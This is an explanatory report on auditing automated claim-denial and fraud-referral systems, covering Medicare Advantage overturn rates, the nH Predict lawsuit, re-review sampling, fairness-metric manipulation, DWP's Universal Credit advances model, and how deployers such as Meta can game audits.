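These limits treat every reversal as a false denial, which insurers dispute. Their trade association, AHIP, told the inspector general that some denials are administrative, for example because a provider is outside the plan's network. AHIP also said that reversals often come after a provider's office supplies information missing from the first request, according to Becker's *Health plans challenge OIG’s MA post-acute findings*. In such cases, the insurer may have decided correctly on the evidence it had.

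If new documents explained half of the skilled nursing reversals, and those denials had been correct when the insurer made them, the range for the wrongful share would fall from 17–99% to about 9–91%. AHIP's reply, as reported, doesn't include the actual share of reversals that new documents explain.

But a refusal can be wrong even if the insurer reverses it only after receiving new documents. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS OIG, 2022), an earlier study in which doctors reviewed individual files, describes an insurer that refused a scan for an 81-year-old with cancer of the womb. Her provider sent more information and won an appeal five weeks after the original request. The inspector general's doctors concluded that the original request already contained enough evidence. In another case, the insurer refused a Botox treatment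 for incontinence because it lacked records of earlier use, though these were already in the file.

An auditor can get the date on which each document arrived and have reviewers decide the case twice, first on the file as it stood on the day of the refusal and then on the complete file. The audit should report the number of wrongful denials found in each review, because the first tests the insurer's decision and the second tests whether the patient was entitled to the care. A cheaper option for future audits comes from the health policy researcher Miranda Yaver, quoted in Connole (2026), *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*. She proposes that insurers record a reason for every reversal, such as a billing code error or a change in the patient's condition. Someone would have to check a sample of those reasons, because the insurer would be writing them about its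 own mistakes.

KFF also raises the possibility that insurers find it cheaper to give in when few people appeal, even where the refusal was correct. If an insurer upholds its refusal, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and a loss there lowers the plan's star rating, Medicare's public quality score. An overturn rate of 99.7% could therefore mean that nearly every appealed refusal was wrong, or that the insurer concedes nearly every appeal regardless of merit. The second explanation would still be bad for patients, because ill patients who don't appeal could go without care.

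An insurer deciding its own appeals can also wrongly uphold a refusal. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Appeal Outcomes and Audit Findings Raise Concerns* (2018) noted that independent reviewers reversed additional refusals at later stages of appeal. The upper limits for rehabilitation and long-term hospitals may therefore be too low.

Counting reversals can also hide repeated refusals of the same patient. Glennette Kell, one of the patients suing UnitedHealth, says she won an appeal over her nursing care on 27 September 2023, but that the insurer had issued a second refusal the day before. She received a third in October and lost her appeal against it. An auditor who counts only appeals would record one win and one loss, and could miss the second refusal. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations has asked UnitedHealthcare how many patients it refused again after they won an appeal,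 and any auditor of ongoing care needs the same figure.

### The 90% claim against nH Predict

The widely repeated claim that nH Predict, naviHealth's length-of-stay algorithm, has a 90% error rate comes from Kell's lawsuit, known as the Lokken case after a patient who died in 2023. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth knows about this error rate but still uses the tool to override doctors.

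The plaintiffs allege that insurers or judges reverse more than 90% of refusals on appeal, and they infer from this overturn rate that the tool is wrong 90% of the time. They make the allegation "upon information and belief", meaning they believe it but don't claim first-hand knowledge. They also cite a senator's statement that over 80% of prior authorization refusals are reversed on appeal.

The plaintiffs add that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. That figure comes from KFF's analysis of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans. For prior authorization denials in Medicare Advantage, KFF's figure is 11.5%, as Connole reports. If both of the plaintiffs' figures were right, the wrongful share of denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. A lower appeal rate strengthens their argument that UnitedHealth escapes scrutiny, but it also makes their 90% reversal rate less informative about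 people who didn't appeal.

The inspector general's data narrow the range somewhat. Overall, 18% of skilled nursing refusals were appealed, and 95% of those appealed were reversed. At those rates, 90% of all refusals could have been wrong only if about 89% of the unappealed ones were. No published re-review has tested whether they were. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the true share lower.

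Knowing what share of denials were wrongful would not give the tool's error rate. The inspector general counted naviHealth's refusals regardless of the algorithm's part in them, and naviHealth has said that the tool is only a guide. The inspector general's figures cover requests for admission, while many of the plaintiffs lost coverage partway through a stay. Because naviHealth refused only 14% of admission requests, only 14% of its decisions would be wrong even if every refusal were wrong and every approval right. Measuring the tool's errors would require its projection for each patient, a re-reviewer's judgement of how long that patient qualified for care, and the staff's actual decision.

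UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies the 90% error rate and objects that the reversal figure appears to describe the whole market. That objection is somewhat weaker now that the inspector general has reported a 97% reversal rate for naviHealth itself. The evidence supports the narrower claim that patients who appealed naviHealth's skilled nursing refusals nearly always won. The case may eventually produce better evidence because, as Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (2026) explains, UnitedHealth has had to turn over internal information.

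### Unequal appeals can hide bias

Appeals are even less reliable for comparing groups. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 300 people in each of two groups. If 20% of those in group A appeal and win, but only 5% of those in group B do, the insurer reverses 60 denials in group A and 15 in group B. An auditor who counted reversals would conclude that group A suffered four times as many wrongful denials, although both groups had 300.

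Real bias can go undetected in the same way. If the insurer wrongly refused 900 people in group B instead of 300, there would be 45 reversals on record, still fewer than group A's 60. Comparing overturn rates wouldn't expose the bias either, because if only people with valid claims appeal and all of them win, the rate is 100% in both groups.

Some groups probably appeal less than others. AMA's *Over 80% of prior auth appeals succeed. Why aren’t there more?* reports that many doctors' practices lack the staff and time to file appeals, and that patients may not know they can. A patient's chance of appealing therefore depends partly on their doctor's staffing. Yaver adds that older people with cognitive decline may find it especially hard to appeal. Neither source measures how far appeal rates differ by race, sex or income, so an auditor has to request appeal counts for each group.

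HHS OIG found that insurers and their contractors denied 40% of nursing home residents' requests for skilled nursing care, compared with 11% of everyone else's. The gap may reflect bias, but more of the residents' requests may also fall outside the coverage rules because residents already receive some care where they live. HHS OIG recommended that CMS find out the reason. Appeals can't show whether the denials were biased if residents are less able to appeal, so the auditor has to review the case files.

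### How the inspector general re-reviewed refusals

HHS OIG's 2022 study is a useful model for a re-review. The inspector general began with a complete list of the refusals that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. There were about 283,000, mostly refusals to pay for treatment already given. The inspector general randomly selected 250 refused prior authorization requests and 250 refused payments. It then removed 70 cases that were not real coverage decisions or fell outside the study, such as duplicate bills and requests for gym memberships, leaving 430.

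The inspector general deliberately sampled fewer cases from the insurers with the most refusals, to spare them the work of supplying files. For prior authorization, the sample included 50 of 5,177 refusals from the two largest sources and 120 of 2,514 from the nine smallest. Each sampled case therefore represents about 104 refusals in the first group and about 21 in the second. An auditor who samples this way must weight the results accordingly, or the small insurers will count too heavily.

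Specialists in Medicare's coding and coverage rules checked every file and asked insurers for missing records. They settled 268 cases on administrative grounds, such as a missed deadline. The inspector general sent each of the other 162 to a doctor in a relevant specialty. If that doctor found the service unnecessary, the refusal counted as correct. If the doctor found it necessary or wanted a second opinion, a panel of three doctors discussed the case and had to agree before it could count against the insurer. A coding specialist then checked that the request also met Medicare's other rules.

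One doctor could confirm a refusal, but rejecting a refusal took three. This probably made the final estimate of wrongful denials too low. The inspector general also gave reviewers training and a written protocol, tested the protocol with some of them beforehand, and had a second specialist independently repeat part of the work.

The reviewers found that 13.3% of the refused prior authorization requests had met Medicare's coverage rules (95% confidence interval: 8.9% to 19.3%). That is an estimated 1,631 refusals in one week, or nearly 85,000 a year if that week was typical. The share was 18.1% for refused payments, and most of those errors occurred because staff overlooked documents or claims software was programmed incorrectly.

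The study also shows that appeals had exposed few of the wrongful denials. Insurers had reversed only about 343 of the estimated 1,631 wrongful prior authorization denials within three months, or roughly one in five. Yet in the sample, they reversed every wrongful denial that someone appealed. Since only about 13% of denials were wrongful, this is a strong reason not to read an overturn rate as an error rate. The 13% covers all kinds of service in 2019 and can't be applied to skilled nursing in 2024. The sample contained too few wrongful denials to give a reliable figure for any one service.

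The study had two weaknesses that a new audit could avoid. Its reviewers relied on the records that insurers sent and couldn't tell whether anything was missing. An auditor can request the provider's copy of the file in a subset of cases and compare the two. Some insurers also found errors while preparing files for the study and reversed those refusals. The inspector general left these out of its count of reversals because they might never have happened without the study. An auditor should save a copy of all decisions before telling the deployer which cases are in the sample.

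### How many cases to re-review

For a simple random sample, the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here *p* is the share of refusals that reviewers find wrongful and *n* is the number they review. If reviewers examine 400 refusals and find 30% wrongful, the margin is about 4.5 percentage points, so the true share probably lies between 25.5% and 34.5%. Even this modest re-review gives a much narrower range than the 17% to 99% from the appeals record. Halving the margin requires reviewing four times as many refusals. The total number of refusals has little effect on the margin unless the sample is a large part of it.

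Comparing groups takes more cases because both estimates are uncertain. With 200 refusals from each of two groups and a wrongful share near 30%, the margin of error on the difference is about 9 points, so the audit could easily miss a gap of 5 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 645 cases per group. If a group makes up a tenth of refusals, a random sample of 400 would include only about 40 people from it, which leaves a margin of 14 points for that group. It is better to draw a separate sample from each group and weight the results when calculating the overall figure.

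An auditor with a small budget can combine the two methods by re-reviewing only refusals that nobody appealed. Suppose reviewers check 400 of these and find that 30% were wrongful. For skilled nursing, the overall wrongful share would then be the 17.1% reversed on appeal plus 30% of the 82% never appealed, or about 42%, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. This estimate assumes that every reversed refusal was wrongful, so reviewers should also check some appealed cases.

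Larger samples don't correct reviewers' mistakes. Suppose 40% of denials in one group and 20% in the other are wrongful, and reviewers misjudge one in ten wrongful denials and one in ten justified ones. They will report 42% and 26%, shrinking the gap from 20 points to 16. Having two reviewers decide the same cases independently shows how often they disagree. Removing details of race or sex that have no bearing on the medical question prevents reviewers from adding their own bias.

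Finally, auditors can estimate the share of denials that are wrongful from a sample of denials, but the false denial rate also depends on how many approvals were valid. Where denials are rare, a small sample of approvals is enough. If an insurer denies 12% of requests and 30% of those denials are wrongful, the false denial rate is 3.9% if all its approvals were valid and 4.1% if 95% were. Errors among approvals would change the rate more for rehabilitation, where insurers deny over half of requests.

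### Who chooses the reviewers and writes the standard

The deployer should not draw the sample or recruit the reviewers. In the 2022 study, the inspector general hired the reviewers, and the insurers supplied files and explained their decisions. If a deployer commissions the audit itself, the outside auditor should still draw the sample and recruit the reviewers.

The written standard can affect an audit's result as much as the choice of reviewers. One insurer in the study refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years, and the insurer's criteria allowed only one such device in that time. Medicare's rule has no such limit, and the doctors found that the patient could not walk safely with a cane. The refusal was correct under the insurer's criteria but a false denial under Medicare's. An audit that uses the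 deployer's internal criteria as its standard can only show whether staff followed them.

The standard should therefore come from the rules that create the entitlement, such as Medicare's coverage rules, a benefits statute or a platform's published policies. The inspector general wrote its protocol with doctors and coding specialists, after consulting CMS and the contractor that hears outside appeals. CMS told the inspector general that insurers may add their own criteria if these are evidence-based and don't contradict Medicare's rules, but it had not explained in enough detail what would count as a contradiction. The inspector general could therefore say that 13% of refused requests met Medicare's rules, but not how many of those refusals CMS would consider improper. Reviewers can handle this by counting refusals that were wrong on any reading of the rules separately from those that were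 wrong only on a disputed reading.

A regulator may already be doing much of this work. CMS audits some insurers every year and examines samples of their denials, but as of the inspector general's 2022 report, CMS did not calculate what share were inappropriate. If those samples are random, or CMS could make them random, it would mainly need to record each verdict and the patient's group, then publish the totals.

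## Fix the scope, groups and measures before seeing results

A re-review can show how many valid claims a deployer refused, but in a self-audit the deployer decides whether to do one, which claims it covers and which results to publish. Each choice may be defensible and every sentence in the report true, yet readers can still be misled about how the system treats people. An auditor who makes these choices after seeing the results can pick the most flattering version. The remedy is to write the choices down before seeing the results and lodge them with someone outside the organisation.

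### Equal refusals, unequal mistakes

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims from each of two groups. In each group 800 claims are valid, and the insurer refuses 200.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims refused | 20 | 100 |
| Invalid claims refused | 180 | 100 |
| Invalid claims approved | 20 | 100 |
| Refusal rate | 20% | 20% |
| False denial rate | 2.5% | 12.5% |

Both groups have the same denial rate, but the insurer is five times as likely to refuse a valid claim from group B as one from group A. The rates match because it also approves more invalid claims from group B, which doesn't help the people whose valid claims were refused.

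A deployer that profits from denials will find it convenient to measure the gap in denial rates between groups. Calculating that gap doesn't require re-reviewing claims, so the audit never produces a count of valid claims refused, which claimants' lawyers could use. Closing the gap can also be profitable. If two groups file the same number of claims and an insurer refuses 200 from group A and 260 from group B, it could close the gap by refusing another 60 from group A. Reducing false denials, by contrast, means paying valid claims. Even a gap in false denial rates can close because the insurer refuses more of group A's valid claims, so an audit should publish each group's rate as well as the difference.

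An auditor should also report the denial-rate gap, but next to the false denial rates. Researchers often choose the gap because it is simple, according to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), a paper on platforms that manipulate fairness audits. A deployer can calculate it every week and send reviewers wherever it changes suddenly. It also doesn't depend on judging which claims were valid, which helps when the only record of validity is past decisions that may be biased. Under US discrimination law, as summarised in *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024), a system may not produce unequal outcomes unless it serves a legitimate business goal that no less discriminatory alternative would achieve.

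Reporting several measures won't settle every argument, because the measures can conflict. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) cites the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that people with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. Both findings could be true because black defendants reoffended at a higher overall rate, and when rates differ, an imperfect score can't satisfy both tests. The paper doesn't accuse either side of choosing its measure in bad faith. But an insurer will face the same conflict if the share of claims that are valid differs between groups, and once it has seen the results, it can defend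 whichever measure it passes.

### How the other choices can hide the difference

The insurer in the example has other ways to hide group B's false denials. Suppose a nurse signs every refusal. Claims and group A's false denials are spread evenly through the year, but 90 of group B's 100 false denials come after July, when the insurer starts using the software. A third group, C, has 3,200 valid claims and a false denial rate of 2.5%.

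| Choice | Convenient version | What the insurer can truthfully report |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in scope | Only refusals without a human signature | The software refused nobody |
| Groups | Merge B with C | The gap in false denial rates is 2 points |
| Measure | Denial-rate gap | The gap is zero |
| Period | January to June | Groups A and B have the same false denial rate, 2.5% |
| Threshold | A group passes if its approval rate for valid claims is at least 80% of the other's | Group B passes, at 90% |
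| Publication | One figure for A and B together | The insurer approved 92.5% of valid claims |

Many laws and company policies already require a person to sign refusals, so an audit limited to fully automated decisions could miss many of them. The auditor should include every decision the model could have influenced, for example by flagging a claim, moving it to a slower queue or summarising the evidence for the person who signs.

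The threshold in the table is the four-fifths rule, which comes from US employment guidelines. Group B passes when the auditor compares approvals of valid claims, because its rate of 87.5% is about 90% of group A's 97.5%. If the auditor compares refusals of valid claims, group B fails by a wide margin, because its rate of 12.5% is five times group A's 2.5%. A protocol therefore has to specify which rate the rule applies to.

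Auditors often have a sound statistical reason to leave out a small group, but they can also hide a difference by checking too few cases. If reviewers examine 40 valid claims from each group, they can expect to find one false denial in group A and five in group B. The margin of error on that ten-point difference is about 11 points, so the insurer can report that it found no statistically significant difference. If reviewers examine all 800 valid claims in each group, the margin falls to 2.5 points.

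Scientists who manipulate their statistics usually want a significant result, but Meding and Hagendorff point out that a company may want the opposite. One method they describe is adding groups to the analysis or removing them. Adding groups can hide bias because of a standard safeguard, the Bonferroni correction. More comparisons turn up more differences by chance, so the correction divides the usual 5% cut-off by the number of comparisons. Suppose reviewers find two false denials among 80 valid claims from group A and ten among 80 from group B. If the groups' true rates were equal, a difference this large would arise only about 1.5% of the time, so it counts as significant. If the insurer also compares nine other pairs of groups that nobody was worried about, the cut-off drops to 0.5% and the difference is no longer significant.

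### Auditors who believe their own results

An auditor can make all these choices in good faith. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments on how working for an interested party affects people's judgement.

The first experiment involved 139 professional auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. The auditors' own valuations also leaned towards the client, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The experiment probably understates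 the effect of a real client, since nobody had a fee to lose. The participants also had reason to be careful, because they had recently left Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

In the second experiment, 112 members of the public worked in groups of four, playing the buyer and seller of a company and an agent for each. All four read the same information. After advising their clients, the agents gave the researchers a private valuation. The researchers asked them to be impartial and paid them $3 extra if they came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew they might be biased but badly underestimated the bias. Sellers' agents thought their role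 had raised their valuations by about $0.9 million, but they were $2.9 million above the experts. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by $0.1 million, but they were $4.2 million below.

Some agents earned a flat fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped the client would reward them with further business. These pay arrangements made no significant difference to the agents' private valuations. With only 56 agents, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, so it doesn't show that bonuses are harmless. It does suggest that removing bonuses isn't enough to prevent bias, because agents on flat fees were biased too. In the third experiment, every agent had a flat fee, and sellers' agents still valued the company at $16.5 million, compared with $11.3 million for buyers' agents. When the researchers let agents bet that their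 valuations were within $1.5 million of the experts', 57% took the bet, but only 25% of all agents were that close.

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this process "moral seduction", meaning that professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. But in *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game*, auditors' self-serving bias disappeared when they belonged to groups that pressed them to conform to group goals. In a self-audit, the result would depend on the group. A team of auditors with its own professional standards might resist the employer's influence, while staff who identify with the company's savings target might feel it more strongly.

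Valuing a company involves more judgement than counting refusals. The table above lists most of the judgement calls in a bias audit. An auditor who makes them before seeing any results doesn't yet know which choices the employer would prefer.

### Searching until a model looks fair

A deployer can also keep the audit fixed and change the model. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, explain that a prediction problem almost always has several models that perform equally well but affect groups differently. That is a good reason to search for a fairer model, since it may be just as accurate, but the search can also turn up one that only looks fairer.

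Suppose a deployer tests 100 equally accurate models, each of which wrongly denies 7.5% of valid claims in one group and 12.5% in the other, a true gap of five points. The deployer checks each model on 200 valid claims per group, so chance typically moves the measured gap by about three points in either direction. If these chance errors are independent across models, there is about an 81% chance that at least one model will have a measured gap of exactly zero. The deployer can truthfully report that it searched for the fairest model and that the model it chose passed the test, but on new claims the gap will return to around five points. Real models tested on the same claims tend to make similar errors, which lowers the 81%, but the chosen model will still tend to look fairer than it is.

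Black, Gillis and Hall call this "d-hacking" and demonstrate it in their paper. A plan for related research under Gillis, published by Columbia University's Data Science Institute (2022), raised the worse possibility that the model with the best fairness score in the original data could be more discriminatory than its rivals on new data. The defence is to hold back a set of claims from the search and test the chosen model on it once. The audit should also state how many models the deployer tried.

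*One Model Many Scores* (2023) found that changing only the evaluation method gave the same model vastly different fairness scores, using the example of predicting public health insurance coverage. The paper proposes a "multiverse analysis", in which the auditor runs every reasonable combination of choices and reports all the results. An audit with three definitions of scope, four ways of grouping people, three measures, three periods and two thresholds would produce 216 results. The method is useful where experts disagree about the right choice, but somebody still has to decide which options are reasonable, and a deployer could pad the list with options that favor its system.

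### The UK benefits department's fairness analysis

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to check requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first benefit payment. The model refers high-risk requests to staff, who approve or decline them.

DWP was slow to publish its tests of the model. It said in an annual report that a fairness analysis did not "present any immediate concerns", but gave no results. The legal charity Public Law Project objected to this omission in *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*, then used freedom of information law to obtain an 11-page analysis from February 2024. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that the analysis showed statistically significant disparities in every characteristic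 DWP analysed, including age, disability, marital status and nationality. After criticism from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, DWP promised to publish its analysis of bias.

The result was DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), which covers April 2024 to March 2025. It compares groups by how often the model referred their requests and how often staff then declined the referred requests. A figure of 2 means this happened twice as often as in the comparison group.

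| Group (comparison group) | Referred by the model | Declined after referral |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 (35–44) | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 (35–44) | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 (35–44) | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 (35–44) | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over (35–44) | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals (UK nationals) | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples (single claimants) | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness (did not) | 0.37 | 0.55 |

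DWP treats any figure outside 0.80 to 1.25 as notable. It urges caution about the oldest group, which made up only 0.1% of requests. The results for people aged 55 to 65 are harder to dismiss, because the model referred them nearly three times as often but was right about them much less often. DWP accepted that the model was not working as well as it should for some age groups and for non-UK nationals, and said it would retrain the model.

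DWP calls a result "good" when both figures move in the same direction. On that basis it approved the result for couples, although staff declined their referred requests only a quarter as often as those of single claimants. The assessment gives these ratios without the percentages behind them, but they allow a further check. If *R* is the first figure in the table, *r* the second and *p* the share of referred requests that staff declined in the comparison group, then:

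relative chance of a needless referral = R × (1 − r × p) / (1 − p)

A referral is needless here if staff later approved the request. For people aged 55 to 65, the ratio of needless referrals is at least 2.8, whatever *p* is, and for non-UK nationals it is at least about 2.3. For couples, it is above 1 if staff declined more than about 21% of single claimants' referred requests. Couples may therefore have had more needless referrals than single people, even though DWP classed the result as good.

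The analysis also counts a referral as correct whenever staff declined the request. If staff wrongly declined requests from one group, their mistakes would make the model look more accurate for that group. Only reviewing the declined requests again could reveal this.

DWP measured just one legally protected characteristic, age. It uses answers to its optional equality questions only when at least 70% of people respond, and fewer than 70% of the people the model referred had responded. This threshold is a reasonable guard against misleading data, but it leaves race and sex untested. DWP also stated that nationality is not a protected characteristic, although section 9 of the Equality Act 2010 includes nationality in its definition of race. Outsiders can't fill these gaps, partly because DWP withheld even the model's name and version from its official transparency record, *Universal Credit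 Advances Model*.

DWP concluded that it had "minimal concerns" about discrimination and kept using the model. It argued that a person makes every decision, that the model finds fraud about three times as well as random selection, and that the referred requests that staff approved took a median of only one day longer. The delay figure leaves out everyone whose request staff wrongly declined. DWP also cited the scale of fraud and error in advances, but its estimate runs from zero to £60 million, out of £0.8 billion paid.

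In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a watchdog for EU citizens' rights in the UK, closed its inquiry into the model. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says that classified material from DWP satisfied the IMA that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. But a model that never receives nationality can still refer more foreign nationals by using other details that differ between the groups. DWP's own figure of 2.27 measures that outcome, and the IMA's notice doesn't explain it.

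In October an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023, with results by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and it contained no figures for any group. That can be consistent with the 2025 assessment if a staff check doesn't count as a fraud investigation, so the definition of scope was enough to avoid the question. DWP's use of AI is growing. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the department was testing a model to choose existing claims for review, and that staff would again make all the decisions.

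### UnitedHealthcare's tests of automated review

DWP at least compared groups. UnitedHealthcare's internal tests concentrated on speed and denials, according to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). The Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations wrote the report, drawing on the company's own minutes and presentations.

In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a model that sorted treatment requests into those it could approve automatically and those that staff had to review. An internal committee learned in April that the tests had produced "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning more denials. According to the minutes, the increase came from evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. If so, at least some of the extra denials were correct. But reviewers can also miss evidence for approval, and the subcommittee's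 account mentions no check for that, no count of valid requests refused and no comparison between groups of patients. The internal committee tentatively approved the model in May.

Committee members did ask about bias in a second tool, which points reviewers to the relevant evidence in a patient's file. They were told that the doctor or nurse on the case had to verify that the evidence was acceptable. That requirement made somebody responsible for catching bias but did not measure whether there was any. Tests had shown that the tool cut six to ten minutes from each review, which may have left less time for that check.

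When CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, tested a model for automatically approving hospital and nursing home admissions, it counted only the errors that cost it money. It defined a "Mistake" as an automatic approval of a request that staff thought CVS should have denied. At a setting designed to save money, the mistake rate was 1.5%. A setting that approved more requests raised it to 2.1%, which added over $8 million in costs across nearly half a million requests. The definition makes some sense for software that can only approve, but it leaves out valid requests that the model passes to human reviewers, who then refuse them. CVS did not use the model until May 2023, and then only for skilled nursing.

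The subcommittee's figures also show that an audit of all requests together would have missed large increases in denials for some categories of care. UnitedHealthcare's overall denial rate rose only from 7.3% to 7.6% between 2019 and 2022, but the denial rate rose from 8.7% to 22.7% for care after a hospital stay and from 1.4% to 12.6% for skilled nursing.

Critics can choose convenient comparisons too. The subcommittee highlights a 54% rise in Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals between 2020 and 2022. Humana's denial rates fell in 2020, when it suspended some checks during the pandemic, so starting from that year makes the increase look larger.

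### Keep the self-audit, but lodge the plan first

These tests had strengths. Before UnitedHealthcare switched the model on, its committee knew that denials had risen. The public found out three and a half years later, after the subcommittee had reviewed more than 280,000 pages of documents. DWP mixes low-risk requests with those its model has flagged and doesn't tell staff which are which, so the model's score can't influence them. An outsider couldn't run that experiment without DWP's help.

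Self-audits can also be more candid if lawyers commission them. In the US, attorney–client privilege can keep communications made for legal advice out of court, so staff can look for problems without giving claimants each finding to use in a lawsuit. Privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, such as the claims records. The drawback is that a deployer can test privately until it gets a good result and publish only that one. A sensible compromise is to look for problems under privilege, then run a separate test for publication under a plan the deployer has already filed elsewhere.

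Meding and Hagendorff describe how scientists have tackled the same problem. Researchers register a study's plan with a neutral party before starting, and a journal agrees to publish the results whatever they are. For a bias audit, the neutral party could be a regulator or a public registry that records the date. The plan should settle each choice in the table of convenient versions, along with the sample size and the exact formula for each measure. It should also include a rule for small groups, such as sampling more of their claims or combining several years, so that the auditor doesn't drop them.

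The plan needs to state what happens if the system fails the audit. DWP already had a numerical threshold, which it also uses in its benefit sanctions statistics, so it probably didn't choose the threshold to suit this model. But the threshold didn't commit DWP to any action, so when several groups fell outside it, DWP could weigh the results against the model's savings and decide to keep using the model. A stronger plan might require the deployer to stop using the model for an affected group until a new test shows that the gap has closed.

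Auditors sometimes have good reasons to depart from the plan, for example if a coverage rule changes halfway through the year. They should record the date and reason for each change, and publish the results under both the old and new methods. They can still follow up unexpected findings if they label them as exploratory.

A lodged plan can still be flawed, because a deployer could commit to measuring only the denial-rate gap, or run the whole test privately before lodging the plan. Claimants' representatives should therefore be able to comment on a draft, and the audit should use only claims that the deployer decides after the lodging date. The plan should explain how the auditor will select those claims but not identify them, because a deployer that knows which claims are in the audit can decide them differently.

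## Guard against answers changed for the audit

A filed audit plan fixes how the auditor will measure bias, but the deployer still supplies the answers. If the deployer handles only the audited cases properly, the audit's findings will be accurate for those cases but not for the system as a whole.

### Meta's ad library

Meta did something close to this with its Ad Library, a public database of the ads on Facebook and Instagram. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported the case in December 2025, based on internal company documents, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* has the full text of his report. Meta earns money from scam ads that it should have refused, so the profitable error is a false approval.

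In 2024 Meta feared that Japan would make it verify the identity of every advertiser. According to the documents, doing this worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue. Staff had noticed that Japanese regulators searched Meta's ad library as a "simple test" of how well the company was tackling scams. They identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam ads there, ran those searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent, both from the library and from the platforms. They aimed to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months, staff were finding fewer than 100 such ads a week, and then none for four days running. A legislator from the ruling party told a local news outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing, and Japan did not impose the checks.

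Meta then compiled lists of searches that regulators in other countries were likely to run. It also set its systems to re-check every ad that appeared in a new library search, so a regulator's search could lead to the removal of the ads it found.

Meta's spokesman told Reuters that this was not misleading, because the ads disappeared from the platforms as well, and that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year. Deleting those ads did protect people from them. But once Meta has cleaned up the results of particular searches, those searches reveal little about scam ads that use other words. An insurer could do the same by paying the claims in an audit set while still refusing similar ones. The claimants in the audit set would benefit, but the audit would understate the false denial rate for everyone else.

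### How few answers a deployer has to change

Auditors often test a system by submitting a set of cases and recording its answers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, worked out how many of those answers a deployer must falsify to pass. They use the denial-rate gap and assume that the deployer passes if the gap is within a set tolerance:

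fewest changed answers = (true gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group

The result has to be rounded up to a whole number of answers. In an audit of 400 cases, 200 from each group, each refusal that the deployer turns into an approval lowers that group's refusal rate by half a percentage point. A deployer with an 11-point gap could therefore pass a test with a 10-point tolerance by changing two answers in the group it refuses more often.

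Cheating is even easier when one group is small. If only 40 of the 400 cases come from the smaller group, one changed answer moves that group's rate by 2.5 percentage points. Drawing equal numbers from each group makes cheating harder.

The same formula works for the gap in false denial rates if the auditor counts only valid claims. The insurer in the earlier example wrongly refused 2.5% of valid claims from group A and 12.5% from group B. Suppose the audit set has 200 of its claims from each group, and 160 of each 200 are valid. The set then contains four false denials from group A and 20 from group B. To bring the gap within a tolerance of two percentage points, the insurer must approve 13 of those 20 claims. It doesn't know for certain which refusals were wrong, so it would probably change a few more.

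### Planting cases with known answers

One defence is to plant check queries, which are cases in the audit set whose true system output the auditor already knows. If the deployer's answer to one of them doesn't match, the auditor has caught a change. With *k* check queries and *m* changes among *n* answers:

chance of catching a change = 1 − (1 − q × m / n)^k

Here *q* is the effectiveness of the check queries, meaning the chance that the deployer can't tell one from an ordinary case. With *q* at 0.8 and 400 answers, the formula gives:

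| Answers changed | 5 check queries | 50 check queries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 18% |
| 13 | 12% | 73% |

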